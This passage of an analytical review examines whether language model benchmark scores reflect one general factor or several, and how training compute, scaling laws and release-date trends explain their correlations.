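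### Three factors among early models

In an earlier study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found three factors. They analysed 29 language models, released between 2020 and early 2023, on 27 tasks from the broad HELM collection. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. They chose the number of factors with the Hull method, which looks for the point where another factor would improve the fit too little to justify the extra complexity.

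They interpreted the three factors as comprehension (tasks such as answering questions about a passage or summarising a news article), language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text) and reasoning (mathematics and abstract patterns). The factors accounted for 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance. The total was 82%, which differs from the sum of these figures because of rounding.

The three-factor model fit poorly, with a CFI of 0.70, a TLI of 0.61 and an RMSEA of 0.26, so almost a third of the misfit remained even with three factors. Burnell and colleagues attribute this to the small sample, which is reasonable, since they estimated 351 correlations from 29 models. But if the sample is too small for a good fit, it is also too small to establish that three is the right number of factors. A Bayesian analysis, which is less sensitive to sample size, also found three factors with much the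 same tasks in each. However, it used the same 29 models, so it can't correct for anything unusual about them.

The sample also contained outliers. On the reasoning factor, two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT scored 3.58 and 3.11. The next highest model scored 1.04, and 23 of the 29 models scored between −0.60 and 0. The two InstructGPT models account for 78% of the variance in the reasoning scores, and without them there might have been no separate reasoning factor. On the language modelling factor, a much smaller InstructGPT model scored −4.00, while the next lowest model scored −1.65.

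InstructGPT differs from most of the other models because OpenAI trained it further to follow instructions. Across the whole sample, this kind of training correlated with higher reasoning scores (0.44) and lower language modelling scores (−0.50). Burnell and colleagues find this logical, because the extra training replaces the goal of predicting text with that of being useful. A few extreme models may account for much of both correlations, and developers didn't choose at random which models to train this way. But the result matters more than the number of factors for whether abilities are separable, because it suggests that one decision by a developer can raise one ability and lower another.

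### Newer models and a wider range of tests

Two analyses of more recent models show how much the number of factors depends on the choice of tests. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analyzed the scores of 156 models on 10 popular benchmarks. Parallel analysis indicated one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance. This is a stronger result than a first component accounting for 75%.

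The loadings ranged from 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, to 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge. Squaring the loadings shows that the factor accounts for 89% of the variance in GPQA Diamond but only 59% in Humanity's Last Exam. Terminal-Bench and τ-Bench, which require a model to carry out a task over many steps, loaded at 0.83 and 0.82, so they followed the general factor about as closely as the tests of knowledge did. However, parallel analysis had also indicated one factor in Ilić and Gignac's data, and a one-factor model then fitted those data badly.

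Haznitrama and colleagues suspect that popular benchmarks mostly measure the same thing, and they adapted three psychological tests to look for something different. Across 10 models, the average score on these tests still correlated at 0.86 with the average score on the standard benchmarks. But one test, in which the model completes a pattern of shapes in an image, correlated with the benchmark average at only 0.09. With just 10 models, that result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.57 to 0.68. Qwen3-VL, which anyone can download, solved 49% of these puzzles, and GPT-5 solved 28%. We can therefore infer little from the tight cluster of 10 text benchmarks about how visual skills would fit in.

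Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* covers a more varied set of tests. It reports a principal component analysis of the scores behind the ECI, limited to benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores. The first component captured only about half of the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly even. Among the 12 benchmarks with the most weight, they ranged from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath.

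In a parallel analysis, the second component was barely larger than random data would produce. Its largest positive weights were on The Agent Company (0.42), OSUniverse (0.37) and OSWorld (0.35), which are agentic benchmarks, where a model has to take a series of actions to do office work or operate a computer. The main negative weights were on two tests of understanding videos and images (−0.35 and −0.28) and on the hardest tier of FrontierMath (−0.26).

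The five models with the highest scores on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. A high score means that a model does better on agentic tasks, relative to vision and advanced mathematics, than its general score would suggest. It doesn't mean that the model is better overall. GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini were both among the lowest five, although GPT-5 is far more capable.

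The component is more believable than the parallel analysis alone implies, because random noise would be unlikely to sort models by developer so neatly. But the five Claude models aren't five independent pieces of evidence, because a developer reuses data and methods from one model to the next. They also date from 2024 and 2025, and later versions of Claude may have a different profile. Epoch AI thinks the component reflects Anthropic's priorities, and sees it as slight evidence that scores rise together because developers work on many skills at once.

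### Looking at single questions

A benchmark's total score can hide differences between its questions, so three studies from 2026 analyse models' answers to individual questions.

In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six possible structures using the answers of more than 4,000 models to questions from six benchmarks. They fitted each structure to many random selections of questions and measured how well it predicted answers they had held back. The last column of the table gives the chance that a structure assigns a higher probability to a right answer than to a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

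| Structure | Factors | RMSEA | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | One per benchmark, all unrelated | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One factor | A general factor only | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Second-order | A general factor that acts through six benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Correlated | One per benchmark, free to correlate | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| Bifactor | A general factor and six unrelated benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.95 |
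| Correlated bifactor | A general factor and six benchmark factors, free to correlate | 0.04 | 0.77 |

One factor does reasonably well on both measures. The bifactor structure does slightly better on both, and Hardy and colleagues prefer it. The correlated bifactor structure has the best RMSEA but predicts new answers much worse, which is typical of a structure flexible enough to fit noise in the sample.

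The six benchmark factors may not correspond to six real skills. When Hardy and colleagues assigned questions to benchmarks at random, the flexible structures still fitted well. Pairs of questions also remained correlated in ways that none of the six structures could explain. Part of the good fit of Ilić and Gignac's bifactor model may also come from flexibility, which is a reason for caution about that model.

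The general factor also ranks models differently from the leaderboard's own average. Hardy and colleagues estimated the factor while adjusting for who had submitted each model and how they had tuned it. About 90% of the models in the leaderboard's top tenth stayed there, but only one model in the top 1% did. Even a very strong general factor across thousands of models can therefore leave the order of the best ones uncertain.

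Hardy and colleagues' results on tuning resemble those of Burnell and colleagues. Models tuned to follow instructions did better on the factor specific to IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, and worse on the factor specific to MuSR, which Hardy and colleagues describe as a test of "soft reasoning". The gain was very consistent across selections of questions, with a reliability of 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the loss was much less consistent, at 0.47.

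Benchmark designers often sort questions by subject, and each subject could draw on its own ability. Humanity's Last Exam has eight subject categories, from mathematics to the humanities. Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026), in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, tested 29 models on 428 of the exam's questions. Because 29 models are too few for a confirmatory analysis of that many questions, they simulated sets of 29 models, some with a single ability and some with separate abilities for different groups of subjects, and compared the real answers with the simulated ones.

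In the real data, the subject labels explained 3.5% of the variance in the three main components of the answers. In simulations with a single ability, they explained 3.1% on average, so the real figure is no evidence of separate abilities. When the simulations included separate abilities, the check detected them 79% of the time if they correlated at 0.8, but only about a third of the time if they correlated at 0.9. The answers may therefore still reflect several closely related abilities, though clearly distinct ones are unlikely.

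Another check by Sharma and colleagues, however, gave evidence against a single ability. They ranked the models separately in each subject and correlated the rankings. The median correlation was 0.43, compared with an average of 0.68 in the single-ability simulations, and fewer than 1% of those simulations produced a value as low. Together, the results suggest one dominant ability plus modest strengths and weaknesses in particular subjects.

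With enough data, even tiny departures from one factor become visible. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) used the answers of 1,000 models to all 14,042 MMLU questions. They fitted a model with one ability for STEM questions and another for the rest. The two abilities correlated at 0.965, with practically no chance that the true value was above 0.99. The two-ability model also predicted held-out answers better than a model with one ability.

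A correlation of 0.965 means the two abilities share 93% of their variance, so they are nearly the same. The difference could still affect someone who needs a model for scientific work. Paquin and Jain calculate that a list of the top 50 models by overall score would miss about 22% of the models that belong in the top 50 for science and mathematics. Some of these misses would happen by chance, since many models near the cut-off have almost equal scores.

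### Why the counts differ

Some of the disagreement is only about how to describe the same correlations. In Burnell and colleagues' three-factor model, comprehension correlates with reasoning at 0.51 and with language modelling at 0.43, and reasoning correlates with language modelling at 0.22. A single higher-level factor with loadings of about 1.00 on comprehension, 0.51 on reasoning and 0.43 on language modelling would reproduce all three correlations. "Three factors" and "one general factor" can therefore both be true of the same scores, with the general factor almost identical to comprehension. The calculation can't show which description is right, because three loadings can nearly always reproduce three correlations, and the correlations are very uncertain with 29 models.

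The choice of tests determines which factors can appear. Burnell and colleagues found a language modelling factor because HELM includes four tests of predicting or judging raw text. The 10 popular benchmarks of 2026 include no such tests. A skill measured by only one test in the table can't form its own factor, because the analysis can't separate variance in that skill from variance due to the test's other peculiarities. Combining tests can also hide a skill. Ilić and Gignac put MMLU's questions on computer security into one score with questions on marketing and miscellaneous facts, so their analysis could not have shown whether some models were unusually good at computer security.

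The choice of models matters just as much. A wide range of ability strengthens the general factor, as in Krakauer's table. Near-copies of a model share its strengths and weaknesses, so a popular family with an unusual profile can produce a small factor or make one look more certain than it is. Paquin and Jain's 1,000 models include only 869 distinct ones, which come from 50 combinations of model family and size. The gap between 0.965 and 1 is therefore less certain than a sample of 1,000 would suggest, although a separate estimate from total scores was similar, at 0.977.

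The result also depends on whether a researcher analyses total scores or single questions. A model's answer to one question depends heavily on luck and on details of that question, and these largely cancel out in a total. Correlations are therefore higher between long tests than between short ones. The average correlation was 0.73 across all 12 of Ilić and Gignac's tests, but 0.63 among the six with the fewest questions. Test length also explains part of why correlations are higher for models than for people, who get tired and can't answer thousands of questions. Ilić and Gignac estimate that the reliability of human tests, meaning the consistency of their scores, is about 0.75 to 0.80 in practice, compared with a median of 0.97 for their tests of models. Correcting for a reliability of 0.80 would raise the human correlations from 0.45–0.50 to about 0.56–0.63.

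Finally, researchers have to handle missing scores. Burnell and colleagues left out any model that lacked scores on three or more tasks. Epoch AI filled each gap with a weighted average from the five models with the most similar scores. For a Claude model, these would often be other Claude models, so the method may have exaggerated what the Claude family has in common. Errors in the filled-in scores could also have weakened the first component. A first component that explains half the variance corresponds to an average correlation of a little under 0.5, but Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks when it used only models with real scores on both.

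Missing data are especially misleading when they concentrate in one subject. Sharma and colleagues found that safety filters had blocked some answers to Humanity's Last Exam, and they excluded the models with the most missing answers from their main analysis. They warn that counting missing answers as wrong could make abilities in different subjects appear separate. For example, a filter on questions about pathogens could show up in a factor analysis as a separate biological ability.

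## The general score and training compute

Factor analysis describes how scores vary together without using information about how developers built the models. But the models in these tables differ enormously in training compute, which might account for much of what the general factor captures. In that case, a developer could roughly predict a model's general score from its planned compute before training it, and the general factor might reflect differences in compute more than the structure of ability.

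### Estimating compute

Developers often publish a model's size and the amount of text they trained it on, but rarely the number of operations. Researchers therefore estimate it:

C = 6ND

In the approximation C ≈ 6ND, C is training compute in FLOP (floating-point operations, such as additions and multiplications), N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens, the words and pieces of words in the training text. When the model predicts a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations, so training takes about six operations per parameter for each token.

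Llama-2 70B, a model from Meta, has 70 billion parameters and learned from 2 trillion tokens:

C = 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP

A small model can use more training compute than a much larger one if its developer trains it on far more text. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, list two models that show this. BLOOM has 176 billion parameters and used 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP to train on 366 billion tokens. Llama-3 8B has 8 billion parameters but used 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP to train on 15 trillion tokens. Llama-3 8B answers 66% of MMLU questions correctly, while BLOOM answers 31%, and guessing would get 25%.

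### One scaling law for many families

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's performance to the resources used to train it. Researchers usually fit one to a single family, a set of models that a developer trained in the same way at different sizes. Within a family, the logarithm of the error tends to fall linearly with the logarithm of compute. But most public families contain only three to five models, and a formula fitted to one family doesn't apply to another.

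Ruan and colleagues wanted a law that could use all public models at once. They assumed that compute gives a model a few broad capabilities, and that these capabilities determine its scores. The first of their three equations connects capabilities to ordinary benchmarks:

Bᵢ ≈ γᵢ · S

Bᵢ is a model's result on benchmark i, and S is a short list of numbers, one for each capability. The dot stands for a weighted sum of the capabilities, where γᵢ holds the benchmark's own weights. This resembles a factor model with no error term. Ruan and colleagues calculate S directly from the scores with principal component analysis.

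The second equation connects capabilities to compute:

S ≈ θ log C + ν

Here θ is the rate at which capabilities rise with the logarithm of compute, and ν sets the starting level. All models in a family share θ and ν, but the values differ between families. Within a family, every tenfold increase in compute therefore raises capabilities by the same amount.

For example, suppose there is only one capability, and in an invented family P it equals log₁₀C − 22, where C is training compute in FLOP. A model in family P reaches a capability of 2 with 10²⁴ FLOP. Family Q has better training data, and its capability equals log₁₀C − 21.5, so a model in family Q reaches 2 with about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a third as much. Ruan and colleagues use this kind of conversion to put all models on one scale by calculating how much compute a Llama-2 model would need to match each one. This works even for GPT-4,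 whose training compute OpenAI has not published.

The third equation concerns a new task that played no part in calculating the capabilities:

σ⁻¹(E) ≈ β · S + α

E is the error rate on the task, and σ⁻¹(E) is log(E / (1 − E)), which turns the logistic curve used for Epoch's index into a straight line. The values β and α depend on the task but are the same for every model family. This is a strong assumption, because it implies that two models with the same capabilities should do equally well on the new task, however their developers trained them. A developer's methods can still affect how much capability a model gains from its compute.

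### How well the equations hold

To test the first equation, Ruan and colleagues collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight benchmarks. The first principal component captured nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together captured about 97%. The first component is a weighted average of all the benchmarks, the second emphasises mathematics and programming, and the third mainly reflects programming. Ruan and colleagues didn't standardise the benchmark scores, so the 80% is not strictly comparable with Ren and colleagues' 78.3%.

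For the second equation, Ruan and colleagues plotted the first component against the logarithm of compute and found an R² above 0.9 within families. In the Pythia family, for example, compute rises about 170-fold from the smallest model to the largest, and the HellaSwag score rises from 27% to 70%. A straight line fitted to seven of the models accounts for 99% of the variance in their HellaSwag scores. All seven score about 25% on MMLU, no better than guessing, but Ruan and colleagues report that the first component distinguishes models over at least five orders of magnitude of compute.

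An R² above 0.9 is weaker evidence in the families with the fewest models. With three models and no real relationship, chance alone would produce one about a fifth of the time. Pythia and OPT, with eight models each, provide much better evidence. But within each of these two families, every model was trained on the same amount of text, so compute rose only because the number of parameters did, and the straight-line fits can't show whether model size or data matters more.

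Comparing model families shows that training compute doesn't raise every skill equally. The three models below used similar amounts of compute, but CodeLlama and StarCoderBase specialise in code. HumanEval is a programming test.

| Model | Compute (10²¹ FLOP) | MMLU | HellaSwag | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 84 | 44% | 78% | 13% |
| StarCoderBase | 93 | 32% | 47% | 34% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 106 | 31% | 61% | 34% |

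CodeLlama 7B is especially informative because Meta made it by training Llama-2 7B further, mostly on code. The extra compute made the model much better at programming and worse at the other two tests. Ruan and colleagues' equations can accommodate this, since each family has its own θ and ν for every capability. But it means that the choice of training data can send skills in opposite directions, and that the smooth rise of all scores with compute depends partly on developers training most models on broad mixtures of text. (Losing general knowledge to gain programming skill is not much of a bargain for a developer who wants both, so the example doesn't show that one skill can be held back cheaply.)

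### Predicting stronger models from weaker ones

A formula that fits existing scores may still fail on new models. Ruan and colleagues therefore repeatedly fitted the third equation to weaker models' scores and used it to predict the scores of stronger models.

One test used tasks that other researchers had called "emergent" because models seemed to go suddenly from failing at them to succeeding. The tasks included unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, and arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. By default, Ruan and colleagues fitted their predictions to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama-2 7B and tested them on 30 stronger models. For arithmetic, they lowered the limit to a quarter of that compute, because too many models below the original limit already had nearly perfect scores. The apparent jumps were steep but smooth curves. The broad capabilities predicted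 the stronger models' scores well, and much better than compute did when applied directly across model families.

They also predicted how well GPT-4 would do on two collections of agentic tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard. For each collection, they held out the top tenth of models, which were GPT-4 and Claude 2 for AgentBench and GPT-4 alone for AgentBoard. They then fitted a formula to much weaker models, and it accurately predicted the performance of the held-out ones. Programming had a large weight in both formulas, which is plausible, since a good agent must produce precise instructions.

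The GPT-4 result is limited because the test set contained only one or two models, and the prediction used GPT-4's scores on ordinary benchmarks rather than its compute. The result is evidence that agentic skill correlates with other skills, but it doesn't show that anyone could have predicted GPT-4's agentic skill from OpenAI's compute budget before training began.

The strongest test used models that didn't exist when Ruan and colleagues published their formulas in May 2024. They promised to check the formulas four months later, and by 1 September they had collected 20 new models from eight families, including Llama 3.1 405B, then among the most capable models that anyone could download. They describe the predictions as accurate for emergent tasks and reasonable for school mathematics problems. The mathematics predictions for models answering without step-by-step reasoning were "a bit off",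 but still in line with the general trend. For both kinds of task, predictions based on the capabilities were better than those based on compute.

Publishing the formulas in advance rules out adjusting them to fit the new results, so I would give this test more weight than the others. But the researchers judged the results themselves, and many of the new models were successors to Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi models that they had already used. Four months was also too short for developers' methods to change much.

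### Why parameter count predicts less well

Ilić and Gignac looked only at model size. Among 577 models, the number of parameters had a Pearson correlation of 0.54 with the general factor, which corresponds to about 29% of the variance. The correlation is low partly because the relationship is not linear. General ability rose sharply up to about 10 billion parameters, levelled off between 10 and 20 billion, and then rose slowly. The rank correlation, which does not assume a straight line, was somewhat higher at 0.62.

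Parameter count also leaves out half of the 6ND formula. Combining the general scores that Ren and colleagues list for chat models with Ruan and colleagues' figures for the underlying base models shows how much this can matter:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Tokens (trillions) | Compute (10²¹ FLOP) | General score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5 0.5B | 0.5 | 2.4 | 7.2 | −7.56 |
| Gemma-1.1 2B | 2 | 6 | 72 | −4.07 |
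| Llama-2 7B | 7 | 2 | 84 | −1.86 |
| Falcon 40B | 40 | 1 | 240 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3 8B | 8 | 15 | 720 | 1.10 |
| Llama-3 70B | 70 | 15 | 6,300 | 4.58 |

The six models rank in the same order by training compute as by general score. Compute also explains why Llama-3 8B outscores a model five times its size, since Meta used three times as much compute to train the smaller model. Gemma and Llama-2 7B had nearly equal compute, but their scores differ by more than 2 points, about half of what a tenfold increase in compute typically adds in this table.

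Compute and score will nearly always correlate strongly across six models with such a wide range of compute, so comparing models of similar size is a better test. Ruan and colleagues' data include 14 general-purpose models with 6 to 8 billion parameters and a known amount of training text. Their training compute varies a hundredfold, from OPT-6.7B to Llama-3 8B. Among these 14, the rank correlation between compute and score is 0.97 for MMLU and 0.83 for HellaSwag. Parameter count could have predicted little of this variation. However, compute doesn't explain all of it, because the models with the most compute are also among the newest, and their developers had learned to select better text.

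The correlations also depend on which models were sampled. Most of Ilić and Gignac's models were existing ones that users had adapted or merged, and the median size was 7.24 billion parameters. When many models have the same size but different tuning, parameter count can't explain the differences between them. Ruan and colleagues' base models vary much more in size and haven't had that extra tuning. The higher correlations for compute therefore reflect this difference in samples as well as compute being a better measure than parameter count.

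The relationship extends to chat models, at least on tests of conversation. Ren and colleagues had compute estimates for 21 of their 26 chat models. The rank correlation with MT-Bench, a test of conversations with several turns, was 0.80 for compute and 0.79 for the general score. Both correlations were about 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Compute thus predicted these results about as well as the general score, which is based on a dozen benchmarks.

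### Separating scale from ability

Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that if compute raises most skills together, a general factor may reflect little more than each model's scale. He analysed 4,395 models on 19 BIG-Bench Hard tasks, which range from evaluating logical formulas to detecting sarcasm, and measured scale by parameter count.

Kearns estimated how each task's score depends on the number of parameters and subtracted that effect from the scores. The average rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size contributes to the positive manifold, but three quarters of the average correlation remained. Some of the remaining correlation must still come from scale, because two models of the same size can differ a hundredfold in training compute, and the adjustment doesn't remove that difference.

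He then built a model that treats scale and ability as separate variables, the structured capabilities model. It starts from an ordinary factor model, x = Lf + e, and adds an equation for the factors:

f = w log N + u

N is the number of parameters, w measures how much each ability depends on size, and u is the part of the ability that size doesn't explain. The logarithm and the dependence on size come from scaling laws. The error term e comes from psychology, and Ruan and colleagues' method doesn't include it.

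Kearns also transformed the scores. He adjusted for the chance of guessing correctly and applied the inverse of the logistic curve, which stretches differences near the top and bottom of the scale. This second change has a large effect on his main result:

| Scores | Size included? | Shares of the largest factors |
|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 72%, 16% |
| Transformed | No | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| Transformed | Yes | 41%, 36%, 14% |

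The percentages are shares of the variance that the factors explain, not of all the variance in the scores. The dominant factor split because of the transformation, not because size was included. The middle row doesn't include size, yet its shares are almost the same as the bottom row's. Kearns instead compares the top row with the bottom one and concludes that including size shows the dominant factor to be an illusion.

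The split doesn't eliminate a general factor either. Kearns lets his factors correlate, so what all the tasks share can reappear in those correlations, as it can after rotation. The number of parameters accounted for 47% of the variance in the original dominant factor, so that factor wasn't simply a measure of size. Even if size explained all of the variance, larger models might still do better because they have a general ability that smaller ones lack.

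Including size improved the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, which balance accuracy against complexity. But with the transformed scores, it lowered the CFI from 0.984 to 0.978 and raised the RMSEA from 0.062 to 0.068, so the predicted correlations matched the observed ones slightly less well.

Kearns also tested whether his capabilities predict performance on an unfamiliar task. He left out one of the 19 tasks, estimated each model's capabilities from the other 18, and related them to the missing task using the lowest 80% of its scores. He then predicted the top 20% and repeated the procedure for every task:

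| Method | Average squared error on the top 20% |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 1.156 |
| Observational scaling laws | 1.473 |
| Parameter count alone | 3.561 |

The structured model did better than Ruan and colleagues' method on 12 of the 19 tasks. If the two methods were equally good, it would still win on 12 or more about 18% of the time. Its average error was also lower, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). About 70% of that difference comes from a single task, which involves working out when a person could have done something.

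Kearns describes this as a test on out-of-distribution benchmarks, or benchmarks unlike those used for fitting. That overstates the difference, because all 19 tasks are multiple-choice and come from the same collection. The comparison with parameter count is more convincing. Both methods beat parameter count on all 19 tasks, so a model's scores on other tasks contain a lot of useful information that its size doesn't.

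### Reinforcement learning, inference and better methods

Most of this evidence comes from models trained before the methods behind today's leading systems became common. One of these methods is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. A 6ND estimate based only on the original training text leaves out the compute used to generate these attempts and train on them. Outsiders rarely know how much compute that is.

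The Phi models had a similar problem in 2024. Phi-2 scored 58% on MMLU with 2.3 × 10²² FLOP of training compute, while Pythia 12B scored 26% with about the same amount. Phi's training data included text generated by other models, and Ruan and colleagues think Phi probably looked so efficient because their estimate left out the compute used to generate that text.

A model can also use more compute when it answers. Producing one token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, so a model with 70 billion parameters uses about 1.4 × 10¹³ FLOP for a 100-token answer, and about a hundred times as much if it reasons for 10,000 tokens first. The extra reasoning may raise its score considerably without changing its training compute.

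Ruan and colleagues studied two simple ways of using extra compute at inference on school mathematics problems. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out its reasoning before answering. In self-consistency, it does this five times and the most common answer is used. With either technique, they could predict the scores of stronger models from those of weaker ones, and the benefit of chain-of-thought grew markedly as models became more capable. Extra thinking at this scale supplemented general capability rather than replacing it. However, they note that their study doesn't cover fine-tuning or heavier use of compute at inference, which are the areas that have changed most.

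Better algorithms and data weaken the connection between compute and capability across generations. In the second equation they raise ν, θ or both, so a newer family gets more capability from each FLOP. Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and less capable OpenAI model. Such a reversal is consistent with the equation, which only describes a straight line within a family, but it makes the equation much less useful for forecasting. People outside the company need a new family's θ and ν to predict its scores from its compute, and those are hard to estimate before the models come out.

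The connections between benchmarks are more reliable, because the first and third equations don't involve compute. In 2026, Haznitrama and colleagues analysed 156 models and still found a strong general factor on popular benchmarks. Reinforcement learning could weaken these connections too if developers apply it mainly to mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. CodeLlama's training had already improved one kind of skill while others got worse. If reinforcement learning has a similar effect, a formula fitted to older models might overestimate the other skills of a new model with excellent mathematics scores, and only testing those skills directly would show whether it does.

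## Why benchmark scores rise together

Newer models are usually better than older ones at almost everything, so two skills can correlate strongly in a score table even if they are unrelated. Explaining the general factor starts with working out how much of the correlation comes from this improvement over time. The rest could come from a single ability, from small skills that many tests share, or from developers who work on every benchmark at once.

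### How release dates create correlation

Suppose developers improve two unrelated skills by 20 points a year each. Individual models depart from the trend with a standard deviation of 5 points, independently in each skill, so a model that is unusually good at one for its age is no more likely to be unusually good at the other. If the models came out at a steady rate over T years, the trend spreads their scores evenly over 20T points. An even spread has a variance of one twelfth of the squared range, and the independent departures add 5², or 25. The skills have only the trend in common, so their correlation is the trend's share of the variance:

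r = [(20T)²/12] / [(20T)²/12 + 25]

| Models released over | Variance from the trend | Correlation | First component's share for five such skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four years | 533 | 0.96 | 96% |
| One year | 33 | 0.57 | 66% |
| One month | 0.23 | 0.01 | 21% |

The skills are equally unrelated in all three rows. Yet with four years of models, the first component would account for more than the roughly 80% of variance that Ruan and colleagues found for real benchmarks.

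Real benchmarks differ greatly in the range of model release dates they cover. Epoch AI gives the example of METR Time Horizons, which measures how long a task a model can complete. Its scores run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can differ more from those of other benchmarks.

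### Removing the trend

To separate the trend over time from other variation, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and kept only each model's distance from the line. The slopes ranged from 9 points a year on MMLU to 34 on MATH, a set of competition problems. The share of variance the lines accounted for ranged from 47% on GSM8K to 72% on GPQA Diamond.

Krakauer used five benchmarks, including HumanEval, and 19 models had scores on all of them. The first component captured 90% of the variance before he removed the trend and 77% afterwards. All ten pairwise correlations between benchmarks stayed positive after he removed the trend, with an average of 0.71. He compares this average with 0.82, but that figure comes from a different set of eight benchmarks. For his five benchmarks, a first component of 90% implies an average correlation of about 0.87 before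 he removed the trend, so the trend accounted for more of the correlation than his comparison suggests.

GSM8K and GPQA Diamond had the weakest correlation after he removed the release-date trend, at 0.47. The trend explains 47% of the variance in one benchmark's scores and 72% in the other's, so the trend alone would give them a correlation of √0.47 × √0.72, or 0.58. The remaining correlation applies only to the variance that the trend doesn't explain, so it adds 0.47 × √(0.53 × 0.28), or 0.18. By this rough calculation, the original correlation was 0.76, and about three quarters of it came from release dates.

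In the invented example, removing the trend would leave no correlation, so an average correlation of 0.71 is good evidence that release dates aren't the whole explanation. But release date is an imperfect substitute for training compute, which could also raise many scores at once. Meta released Llama-3 8B and Llama-3 70B together, although the larger model had used nearly nine times as much compute, and subtracting a trend over time doesn't remove that difference.

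### Did the general factor weaken?

Krakauer also divided the models into four periods and analysed each one separately, using MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval:

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

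He thinks developers all took the same approach until early 2024, training larger models on more text, and then began to specialise in reasoning, code and tool use. He believes this is why the share of variance explained by the first component fell from 92% to 64%.

But each period has only three to eight models, which is far too few to establish a fall. With seven models, a single correlation of 0.73 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.96, which includes 0.90. Chance can also produce a large first component with so few models. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of seven models in his parallel analysis, one shuffle in twenty produced a first component that explained about 64% or more of the variance, and this would happen more often with four models. Krakauer accepts that four models are too few to test and calls the result for the last period suggestive.

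Even if the fall is real, specialisation may not have caused it. The second period lasted about a year and the third six months. In the invented example, shortening the period from a year to six months lowers the correlation from 0.57 to 0.25, even though the skills stay the same. Krakauer says the trend within a period is negligible, but scores can rise by up to 34 points a year.

The leading models were also close to the maximum score on several of these benchmarks by late 2024. Standardising the scores then turns gaps of a point or two, which may come from badly written questions, into large differences. This would lower the correlations even if every developer still followed the same recipe.

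When Krakauer added models one at a time in order of release, without splitting them into periods, the first component always explained at least 90% of the variance in the same four benchmarks. It explained 93% once all the models were included, but this analysis could miss a recent change because it includes older models.

Krakauer attaches more importance to another result, from the set of five benchmarks. Adding DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, to the analysis rotated the weights of the first component by 6.4 degrees. He thinks this may mark a change in what it means for a model to be generally intelligent. But weights 6.4 degrees apart have a cosine similarity of 0.994, where 1 means identical, so they would give most models nearly the same general score. Removing DeepSeek V3 from the full set rotated the weights by 5.6 degrees, which suggests that one unusual model caused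 most of the change.

### Negative correlations that arithmetic guarantees

Krakauer's main evidence for specialisation is that, after he removed the first component from the scores on all five benchmarks, seven of the ten correlations between the residuals were negative. The average correlation was −0.24. He concludes that the general factor hides trade-offs between knowledge and code, and between school arithmetic and competition mathematics.

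An average close to −0.24 would appear even without trade-offs. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the first component, from 0.44 to 0.46. If the weights were exactly equal, removing the component would mean subtracting each model's average standardised score from each of its five scores. The five residuals would then add to zero, so a model with a positive residual on one benchmark would have a negative residual on at least one other.

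This fixes the average correlation. Suppose the residuals on each of K benchmarks have variance v, and the average correlation between them is r. Their sum is always zero, so its variance is zero too:

Kv + K(K − 1)rv = 0

r = −1/(K − 1)

For five benchmarks, r is −0.25, which is what five tests of exactly the same ability would give if their scores differed only by chance. Krakauer's figure of −0.24 is almost identical.

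The individual correlations could still contain information, because they aren't all near −0.25. The residuals for MATH and GPQA Diamond correlate at 0.59, and those for GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53. Krakauer calls the first pair reasoning and the second execution. The residuals for GSM8K and GPQA Diamond, which are in different pairs, correlate at −0.80, but this is not separate evidence of a trade-off. All ten correlations add up to about −2.4, and those within the two pairs add up to 1.12, so the other eight must average −0.44.

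The two groups could also reflect difficulty. Leading models mastered GSM8K and HumanEval before MATH and GPQA Diamond. On the logistic curve that Epoch AI uses for its index, a single ability can make easy and hard benchmarks improve at different times. Here is an example with a slope of 0.1 and difficulties of 130 and 150:

| Capability | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 27% | 5% |
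| 140 | 73% | 27% |
| 160 | 95% | 73% |

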